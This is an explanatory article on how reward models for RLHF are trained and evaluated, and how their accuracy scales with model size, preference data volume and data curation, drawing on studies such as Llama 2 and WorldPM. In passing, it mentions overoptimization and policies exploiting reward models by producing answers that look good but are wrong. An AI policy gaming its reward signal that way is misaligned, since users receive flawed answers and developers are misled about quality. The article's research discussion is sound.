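# How Reward-Model Accuracy Depends on Model Size, Quantity of Preference Data and Data Curation

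## How reward models are trained and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers of chat assistants and similar AI systems use it as a stand-in for human judgement. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train the reward model to reproduce those choices, and then use its scores to improve a second model, the policy, which generates the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores can also be used without further training through best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

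Reward models are needed to judge qualities that no rule can check, such as whether a summary keeps what matters in the original or whether a reply to an upset customer has the right tone. They aren't needed when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a math solution with the known result or running code against a set of tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits of rules as a reason to keep working on reward models while rule-based rewards are popular.

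A policy writes too many answers during training for people to score them all. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts for a million episodes, each of which needed a score. Their labelers had spent thousands of hours producing about 65,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons scored the policy's summaries in place of people.

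Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers rather than scores out of ten, because people find comparing easier. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

### From language model to reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The base model converts its input into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer uses them to score every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers replace this layer with one that has a single output, a weighted sum of the internal numbers. Stiennon and colleagues set the new layer's weights at random and initially kept the existing weights in the rest of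 the network, so the model could already process text when training began, but its output did not yet reflect quality.

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, two answers, and a label saying which answer someone preferred. To connect scores with labels, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

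P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

Training then minimizes the average, over all pairs, of this loss:

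loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the labeler chose A, the loss on the example pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training on a pair raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on it, while pairs whose labels it considered unlikely have a large effect, even when those labels are wrong.

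The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73% and the same loss. A raw score of 4.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across two different prompts means little. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero, but this is only a convenience.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's next large project of this kind, which produced the InstructGPT models. The project gathered pairs more efficiently by having labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, memorizing its training pairs and doing worse on new ones. Putting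 all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this. Counting pairs can therefore overstate the amount of data, because 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 separate judgements.

Researchers use the same pairs to test reward models that output only a number, LLM judges, and generative reward models. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict or score.

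### Pairwise accuracy and three kinds of test

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. Guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said the cat illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of that wrong answer scored 4.66. The model fails the comparison with the longer wrong answer but gets full credit for the comparison with the shorter one, even though the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the correct answer there is barely above 50%.

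A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on where the test pairs come from. The easiest test uses pairs that researchers held out from their own data before training. The prompts, the labelers and the models that wrote the answers are then the same in training and testing, so high accuracy shows that the reward model has learned how those labelers choose between those models' answers to similar prompts. OpenAI reduced this overlap for InstructGPT by ensuring that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

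Testing a reward model on pairs from another source shows whether its judgement carries over. In an early test of this kind, Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%. Public benchmarks now serve this purpose and give everyone the same pairs. Changes in the training data can affect held-out and benchmark accuracy differently, so *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports both.

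Best-of-N selection is a harder test than comparing pairs, because the best answer has to outscore every rival, and it is closer to how people use reward models. A model that gets each comparison right 90% of the time would rank the best answer above three rivals only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its errors were independent. The drop in practice is about this large. On the helpfulness questions in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o as a judge got 81.5% of pairs right but only 63.9% of best-of-N lists.

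*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that tracks the true quality of the top-scoring answer as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. This quality can only rise if the reward model is perfect, but it may start to fall if the model is flawed, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that scores well. This is a small-scale case of overoptimization, in which selecting harder for high scores stops improving the answers or makes them worse.

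### Six public benchmarks and where their labels come from

Most published accuracy figures come from one of six benchmarks. The important difference between these benchmarks is who or what decided which answer is correct.

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released RewardBench, which they described as the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Most of its labels follow from how the pairs of responses were built (working code against buggy code, a refusal against a harmful reply, a strong model's answer against a weak model's), and people verified them. Leading reward models now score well above 90% on it.

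Its successor, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Except in one section on questions with several right answers, the reward model must pick one right answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The source of the labels varies by subject:

- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree.
- Small programs checked whether answers obeyed precise instructions.
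- In math, a majority vote among sampled answers proposed the labels and people checked each one.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written criteria and people checked the results.
- Off-topic answers were wrong by design, because a model had answered a subtly altered prompt.
- The makers wrote and verified the questions with several right answers by hand.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop would occur even if the responses were no harder to judge, because the preferred response must score higher than three others instead of one.

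RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, tests whether a reward model picks the right answer regardless of style. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer in most pairs. Each answer has three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Chat answers were checked by people, code by unit tests, and math against reference solutions. In the safety section, the label depends on whether the model should have refused. In 2024, a leading reward model chose correctly in only 46.6% of the comparisons in which the wrong answer had the fancier style, below the 50% expected from guessing.

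*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out human preference, arguing that on hard questions a crowd tends to pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. GPT-4o answered difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding several times each, and the benchmark kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Answer keys and automatic checks labeled the resulting 350 pairs. GPT-4o itself did little better than chance at judging them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has since reported much higher accuracy for the language model Kimi-K3, with 93.5% in one setting and 80.5% in another.

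PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and choose the better reply. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, which automatic checks mark as right or wrong.

RMB contains more than 18,000 pairs of answers covering 49 everyday situations, with prompts from real users. GPT-4 scored each answer, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as the preferred one. To check these labels, Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the human choices on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

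A reward model that scores well on one of these benchmarks may score only moderately on another, so claims of higher accuracy need to specify the benchmark.

### Wrong test labels put a ceiling on the score

People often disagree about which answer is better. In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of labelers agreed on 72% of comparisons, pairs of researchers on 73%, and labelers and researchers on 77%. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or haste rather than differences in taste. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed a comparison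 agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can also produce conformity.

Errors of this kind in a test set lower the score of even an excellent reward model. If the model is right on a share *a* of pairs and a share *e* of the test labels are wrong, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The first term covers pairs where the model and the label are both right. The second covers pairs where both are wrong, which also count as successes. If a quarter of a test's labels are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, or 70%, and a flawless model scores 75%. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. On this test, a real improvement of four points raises the score by two.

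If two labelers each err independently on 17% of pairs, they agree on about 72% (both are right on 69% and both wrong on 3%). An agreement rate of 72% could therefore mean that about 17% of the labels are wrong, not 28%, and the ceiling for a reward model's accuracy would be about 83%. Lambert and colleagues cite a lower ceiling, 60 to 70%, for older held-out sets such as the summarization data. But several models on their leaderboard averaged about 75% over a group of these older sets, which fits the higher figure better. With either ceiling, a score in the seventies on human votes can be a strong result. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B gets 93.7% on RewardBench but 70.6% on the human votes in PPE, and noise in the votes probably explains part of the difference.

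This arithmetic assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers' mistakes, but they are often related. If labelers lean towards long answers, a reward model that learns the same bias scores higher on held-out pairs from those labelers, and its measured accuracy overstates how often it picks the better answer.

### What researchers can change

Developers can try to raise these scores by using a base model with more parameters, collecting more pairs, curating the pairs more carefully, or changing the source of the labels. Curation includes filtering, relabelling and reweighting pairs before training. Labels can come from paid workers, votes on a website, another language model or an automatic check.

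Model size, the quantity of preference data and data curation all vary widely in practice. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. OpenAI used only a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. The Skywork team gathered 40 million pairs, kept 26 million, and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues found that the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard in 2024 had 8 billion to 340 billion parameters and were trained on 10,000 to more than 700,000 pairs. They wrote that there was "no consensus" on how much preference data a good reward model needs.

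A larger model needs more computing power every time it scores an answer, more human labels require more paid hours, and curators spend effort inspecting pairs that may be discarded. Researchers disagree about whether to spend additional money on a larger model and more pairs or on fewer, better pairs, and about whether cheap labels can replace human ones without a loss of accuracy.

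## The case for larger models and more data

Between 2020 and 2023, the best-supported way to make reward models more accurate was to use larger models and more preference data. Researchers already knew that language models improve steadily as they get larger and train on more text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that models trained to rank answers often gain more from size than models trained to imitate good answers. Several teams then varied the size of their reward models and the number of preference pairs, and found that accuracy on held-out pairs generally rose with both. The rival view, that developers should choose their pairs more carefully, had much weaker evidence. As late as 2024, Shen and colleagues described it as folk wisdom and knew of no rigorous study that compared preference datasets.

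### Summaries, where model size mattered most

Stiennon and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, using their comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models of different sizes on varying amounts of data. Accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data and by about 1.8 points with each doubling of the number of parameters. The data doubled three times, up to 64,000 comparisons, and the model size doubled a little more than six times, up to 13 billion parameters. At these rates, the full increase in data adds about 3 points and the full increase in size adds about 11.

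Their 6.7-billion-parameter model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler did. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with an individual labeler.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | Group of labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model before RLHF | 68.6% | 74.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B model before RLHF | 70.8% | 73.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
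| 6.7B model after RLHF | 60.4% | 66.0% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

The larger reward model beat the smaller one by 2 to 5 points, which fits the estimate of 1.8 points per doubling, or about 4 points between these two models. The gaps between the larger model and a second labeler were within the margin of error, but a group of labelers still did 3 to 4 points better than the model.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing doubtful comparisons, and this generally lowered accuracy. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was better than dropping them. Leaving out the labelers who disagreed most with the researchers didn't help either. These results favor quantity, but the data were already fairly clean because the labelers had gone through paid training and the team had dismissed the weakest.

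### A formula from chat data

Two years later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, measured the same trends on conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with an AI system and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers did not filter workers by label accuracy. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one checked more intensively.

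They trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. An appendix to the paper asks whether developers should invest in a larger dataset or in larger models, and gives a rough formula for accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Both logarithms are zero for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, so it would be right about 72% of the time.

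The appendix doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but other calculations in the paper show that it is e. Bai and colleagues write that log(64) is about 4.2 and that log(10)/400 is about 1/174, which is true only of natural logarithms. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the model adds 0.007 × 0.693, or about 0.5 points. With base 10, both gains would be less than half as large.

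Suppose a developer wants to raise accuracy from 72% to 77%. Using more data alone, the developer must increase the number of comparisons by a factor k, where 0.015 × log(k) = 0.05. That makes k = e^3.33, or about 28, which means 2.2 million comparisons instead of 80,000. Using a larger model alone, the factor is e^7.14, or about 1,300, which would mean more than 100 trillion parameters. If both grow together, each must become about ten times as large.

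These figures go well beyond what Bai and colleagues measured. Their largest model was 4,000 times the size of their smallest, and the formula predicts a gain of only 5.8 points across that whole range. A logarithm also rises indefinitely, whereas wrong test labels limit how high accuracy can go. That limit may be low here, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Accuracy might stop rising before it reached 77%.

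Bai and colleagues also estimated the effect of data quantity indirectly. They trained each reward model on the comparisons once, at a fixed learning rate, and treated its accuracy partway through training as the accuracy it would have reached on a smaller dataset. Stiennon and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead.

### Why the studies disagree about size

The two studies rank size and data in opposite order. A third study, from OpenAI, supports the ranking in Bai and colleagues. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained models to answer questions using a web browser. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.4 points, though the trend for size was noisier.

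| Answers compared | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of size | Growth in data for 5 points | Growth in size for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 23 times | 7 times |
| Answers researched on the web (2021) | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 7 times | 5,800 times |
| Chat replies (2022) | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 28 times | 1,300 times |

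The summary and chat studies found nearly the same gains from more data but different gains from larger models, and the summary results are the unusual ones. Noisy test labels cannot explain this pattern, because random label errors shrink the measured gains from size and data in the same proportion.

The best-supported explanation is that the effect of size depends on the task and the data. When Bai and colleagues used the same models and method but trained on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, the smooth trend disappeared, and they gave no formula for these data. Models with a few hundred million parameters behaved very differently from models with a few billion. The seven models that Stiennon and colleagues used lie on both sides of this jump, and a straight line fitted across it is steep, which could be why their estimate of the effect of size is so high.

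Nobody has established what causes the jump. Bai and colleagues suggested that it may occur because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, which would mean that a reward model needs to be about as capable as the writer. The original training data don't fit this explanation well. According to Stiennon and colleagues' published counts, a model of that size wrote a summary in only about 7% of the training pairs. Smaller models and Reddit users wrote nearly all the other summaries.

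The range of model sizes a study tests could also affect its estimate of the gain from size. If the benefit of size fades in very large models, a study that includes them will find a smaller average gain, and *WebGPT* tested models of up to 175 billion parameters. But Bai and colleagues also included much smaller models than Stiennon and colleagues did, and they found a roughly steady trend across the whole range on chat data. The range probably matters mainly on data where accuracy jumps at some model size, because the estimate then depends on how many models fall on each side of the jump.

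Another possible reason is the quality of the answers. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the chat replies, while much smaller models wrote most of the summaries. Bai and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate when both replies are good, and suggested that telling sophisticated replies apart may take more capability. If so, larger models would help more on chat data, but they measured the opposite.

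A difference in training also doesn't explain why size looked less valuable in the chat study. Before training on the crowdworkers' choices, the Anthropic models were trained on public comparisons from internet forums and Wikipedia. Askell and colleagues had found that the benefit of this step seems to grow with model size, so it should have made size look more valuable.

Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model will help as much on one task as on another. The gain from more data varies less, at 1 to 2 points per doubling in all three studies.

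### Llama 2 and its three million comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, describes a much larger collection of 2,919,326 preference comparisons. Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 of them, and most of the others come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest.

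Meta collected its own preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained reward models of several sizes as the data accumulated. Larger models were more accurate with similar amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising when the last batch came in. Meta's researchers concluded that more annotation would improve it further.

The final helpfulness model was right on only 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test, well below the accuracy that Bai and colleagues reached with far fewer comparisons. The test pairs were hard, though. GPT-4, which had no training on Meta's data, got 58.6%. Meta's annotators also rated how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model's accuracy depended heavily on this rating:

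| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Accuracy of the helpfulness model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

The pairs also became harder over time. Each new version of the chat model wrote better answers, so the share of pairs whose answers differed little rose sharply from batch to batch. Low accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence about whether more data help.

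The rising curves are weaker evidence for quantity than they look, because each new batch added more recent pairs as well as more pairs. Meta took 1,000 test pairs from every batch, so the full test includes answers from all versions of the chat model. A reward model trained only on early batches had never seen answers like those in the later ones, and the Llama 2 researchers warn that accuracy can quickly degrade on unfamiliar answers. Some of the improvement probably came from the training data matching the test better, and Meta did not separate this effect from that of quantity.

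A logarithmic law also predicts continued improvement, because a logarithm never levels off. Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Meta had about 640,000 comparisons after ten weeks and added another 778,000 in the final four, which slightly more than doubled the total. For that increase, the formula from Bai and colleagues predicts a gain of a little over 1 point.

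### The rising cost of each further point

The main objection to the scale view is that each additional point of accuracy requires far more data than the last. By the chat formula, gaining 1 point takes about 1.95 times as much data. Starting from 80,000 comparisons, the first point requires about 76,000 more, and the fifth point alone requires about another 1.1 million.

Doubling the preference data is expensive. *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Meta's preference data would cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 for each comparison its annotators made. If each doubling adds 1 point of accuracy, then at that price the next point would cost another $25 million and the one after it $50 million. Meta's researchers raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% without collecting more comparisons, by changing the training loss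 so that the reward model had to separate the scores further when annotators had a stronger preference.

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its researchers found that a reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out pairs than one with 6 billion. But the larger model would have greatly increased the computing power needed to train the policy. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies in preliminary experiments.

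Recent work suggests that returns diminish even faster when the measure is how much a policy improves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on this improvement in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. K limits how far training may move the policy from its starting point.

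The limit depends partly on data because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ × √(2 log n) above the average, which grows very slowly with n. If one answer in a thousand is relevant and K is large enough not to matter, doubling the data from 80,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 7%, and using 28 times as much data raises it by about 29%.

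The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can learn from one answer how to judge a similar one. Aouad and colleagues still found the pattern in their experiments. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of human labelers to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The square root of the logarithm fit the improvement closely, and much better than a straight line or a plain square root did.

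Supporters of scale can still argue that the gains are worth paying for. A constant gain per doubling is useful to a company that can double its data many times, and Meta's collection of preference data doubled about eight times between its first batch and its last. Wrong test labels also shrink measured gains, so the real gains can be larger than they appear.

Developers who use larger reward models can also be less exact about the mix of training data, a benefit that average accuracy does not measure. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and then gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight. The error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

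Later work found that larger reward models also produce better policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion, and rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale used in chess. In a fit to 16 combinations of policy and reward model, each doubling of the reward model's size added 136 Elo points if it gave only an answer and 116 if it reasoned first. A lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of head-to-head comparisons. However, among the reward models that reasoned first, the one with 8 billion parameters produced a slightly better policy than the one with 14 billion.

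The high price of human comparisons matters less if most of the data can come from cheaper sources. Askell and colleagues built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as suspected vandalism. They trained models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on much smaller preference datasets. This first stage helped the models learn more from the same number of fine-tuning pairs, even when the public pairs did not obviously resemble the task. A later project, WorldPM, tested how far reward models can improve by training on millions of forum votes.

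## Which judgements improve with millions of forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of the scale view on human votes. The researchers trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network Stack Exchange. Their results support the scale view only for some kinds of judgement. With more votes, every model got better at spotting flawed answers, but only the largest got consistently better at recognizing correct ones, and none got better at judging matters of taste.

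The method, training on public votes before fine-tuning on a smaller set of labels, comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where Askell and colleagues named it preference model pre-training. Askell and colleagues took 5.8 million of their pairs from Stack Exchange and measured how the first stage affected later fine-tuning on 500 or 5,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, it clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. Wang and colleagues asked a different question, which is how the first stage itself improves a model's judgement as the votes accumulate. (Another project, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), tried pre-training without human votes.)

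### How votes become training pairs

Stack Exchange users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can accept one answer. Wang and colleagues scored each answer as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it. Two answers to the same question with different scores form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. For example, someone asked where a beginner in web development could start freelancing. An answer with 11 votes advised specializing and learning a little server code, and an answer with 8 votes advised building a portfolio first. The training label for this pair records only that the first answer is preferred.

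To test whether a one-vote lead is too small to be meaningful, the researchers trained separate models on pairs with narrow and wide margins. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 85.2% for those trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart. On RM-Bench, the narrow margins did better, by 75.2% to 71.1%. The researchers concluded that the margin makes no real difference, but these results show differences that vary by benchmark.

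They then trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as reward models, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Training took 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs. Because each model saw each pair only once and the learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, a model's performance partway through training is a reasonable estimate of how it would have performed if trained on fewer pairs.

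### The same number of pairs from different websites

Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs from each of three websites and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table shows the accuracy in percent. The last two rows come from a further experiment, in which the researchers scored both answers in each pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped the pairs where the voters' preferred answer scored lower.

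| Source of the pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, correct answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, math site only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 64.1 | 63.5 |

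Switching from Quora to Stack Exchange raised RewardBench accuracy by 15.4 points without adding any pairs. Increasing the Stack Exchange data from 800,000 to 2 million pairs raised it by 1.5 points, to 85.9%. This is a little over 1 point per doubling, close to what the earlier studies of human comparisons found. At that rate, no realistic amount of extra data would make up for a poor source.

The topic of the pairs mattered much less than the website they came from. A model trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well as one trained on the whole Stack Exchange network, even at predicting chat users' votes. Wang and colleagues attribute the quality of Stack Exchange's data to the site's strict moderation. The ranking of the sources depends on the test, since Reddit data scores 8 points higher than Quora data on RewardBench but 5 points lower on human votes.

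Filtering removed Quora's disadvantage, so the problem was largely which answers the voters had preferred. But part of the gain comes from the model that did the filtering, which scores 91.9% on RewardBench, because a model trained on the pairs it approves will partly reproduce its judgements. Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason to leave the 15 million pairs unfiltered, whereas Liu and colleagues made filtering central to Skywork-Reward-V2.

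### Flawed answers, correct answers and matters of taste

During the main training run, Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 sets of test pairs, which they sorted into three groups.

The first group tests whether a model can detect flaws in an attractive answer. The rejected answers contain inserted factual errors, leave something out, or are well written but off topic. Loss on all three test sets fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a roughly constant percentage. Before any fine-tuning, WorldPM reached about 90% accuracy on two of them. Policies exploit reward models that miss such flaws by learning to write answers that look good but are wrong. These results suggest that reward models miss the flaws partly because they are trained on too little data.

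The second group covers coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following precise instructions, where a key or a program can check the answers. Here, whether more data helped depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six test sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on basic coding and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder coding problems and graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. They tested no model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show where the change happens or whether it is sudden.

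The third group measures preferences where no answer is simply correct. Its labels come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators who followed written guidelines (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and GPT-4 (the helpfulness part of RMB). As the number of forum votes grew, loss on these sets soon stopped falling, and on some it rose. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

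Safety tests showed a different pattern from any of these. The models kept their ability to recognize harmful requests, but late in training they got worse at judging replies to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

The third result limits the practical value of the other two, because developers most need reward models for matters of taste. Wang and colleagues write that progress on these depends more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on more pre-training data.

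The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss fell smoothly with the logarithm of the number of pairs until about 12.6 million pairs, when it dropped suddenly. At the same point the gradient, which measures how strongly the data push the model to change, spiked and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model learned a more general way to represent preferences. A sudden drop in one run is weak evidence for that, because it could also be an accident of optimization. Only repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations.

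### How much of the third result is style

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding real progress on matters of taste. Chat users and GPT-4 tend to favor long answers with a lot of formatting. A reward model that learns to ignore length and formatting will disagree with them more often, even if its judgement of the content improves. To separate the two, the researchers predicted each test label from a combined score:

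R = α × D + β · Z

D is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Z contains the differences in four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference in Z is divided by the two answers' total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens (words or word fragments) differ in length by (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5, before a final rescaling. A regression finds the weights α and β that best predict the test labels. This gives every reward model the style bonus that most improves its predictions, so the remaining differences between models must come from something other than style. Setting β to zero gives the result without style control.

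Style control made a large difference on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with model size and training data. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Results without style control had partly hidden the benefit of size on matters of taste.

The models came to rely less on style because most of the training went into learning when voters prefer the shorter answer. Longer answers win more often than not on Stack Exchange, so length is an easy clue. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and on 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed about level, while accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs rose with the logarithm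 of the amount of data. This fits what Askell and colleagues guessed when they found that pre-training on comparisons alone transferred poorly to new tasks, which was that models were learning trivial features such as length. Transfer improved when they also trained the model to imitate the preferred answers.

Style does not explain why extra data failed to help. Even with style control, loss on the third group did not fall as the number of pairs grew, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The clearest case is the trained annotators' labels, where style control barely changed the results and more votes still brought no improvement.

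Growing confidence does not explain why the loss did not fall, because the weight α corrects for it by rescaling all the score differences together. Without this correction, a model that learns to separate answers more sharply has a higher loss on disputed pairs, even if all its choices stay the same. If a model prefers the answer that the test label rejects, its loss is 1.31 when the scores differ by 1 and 3.05 when they differ by 3.

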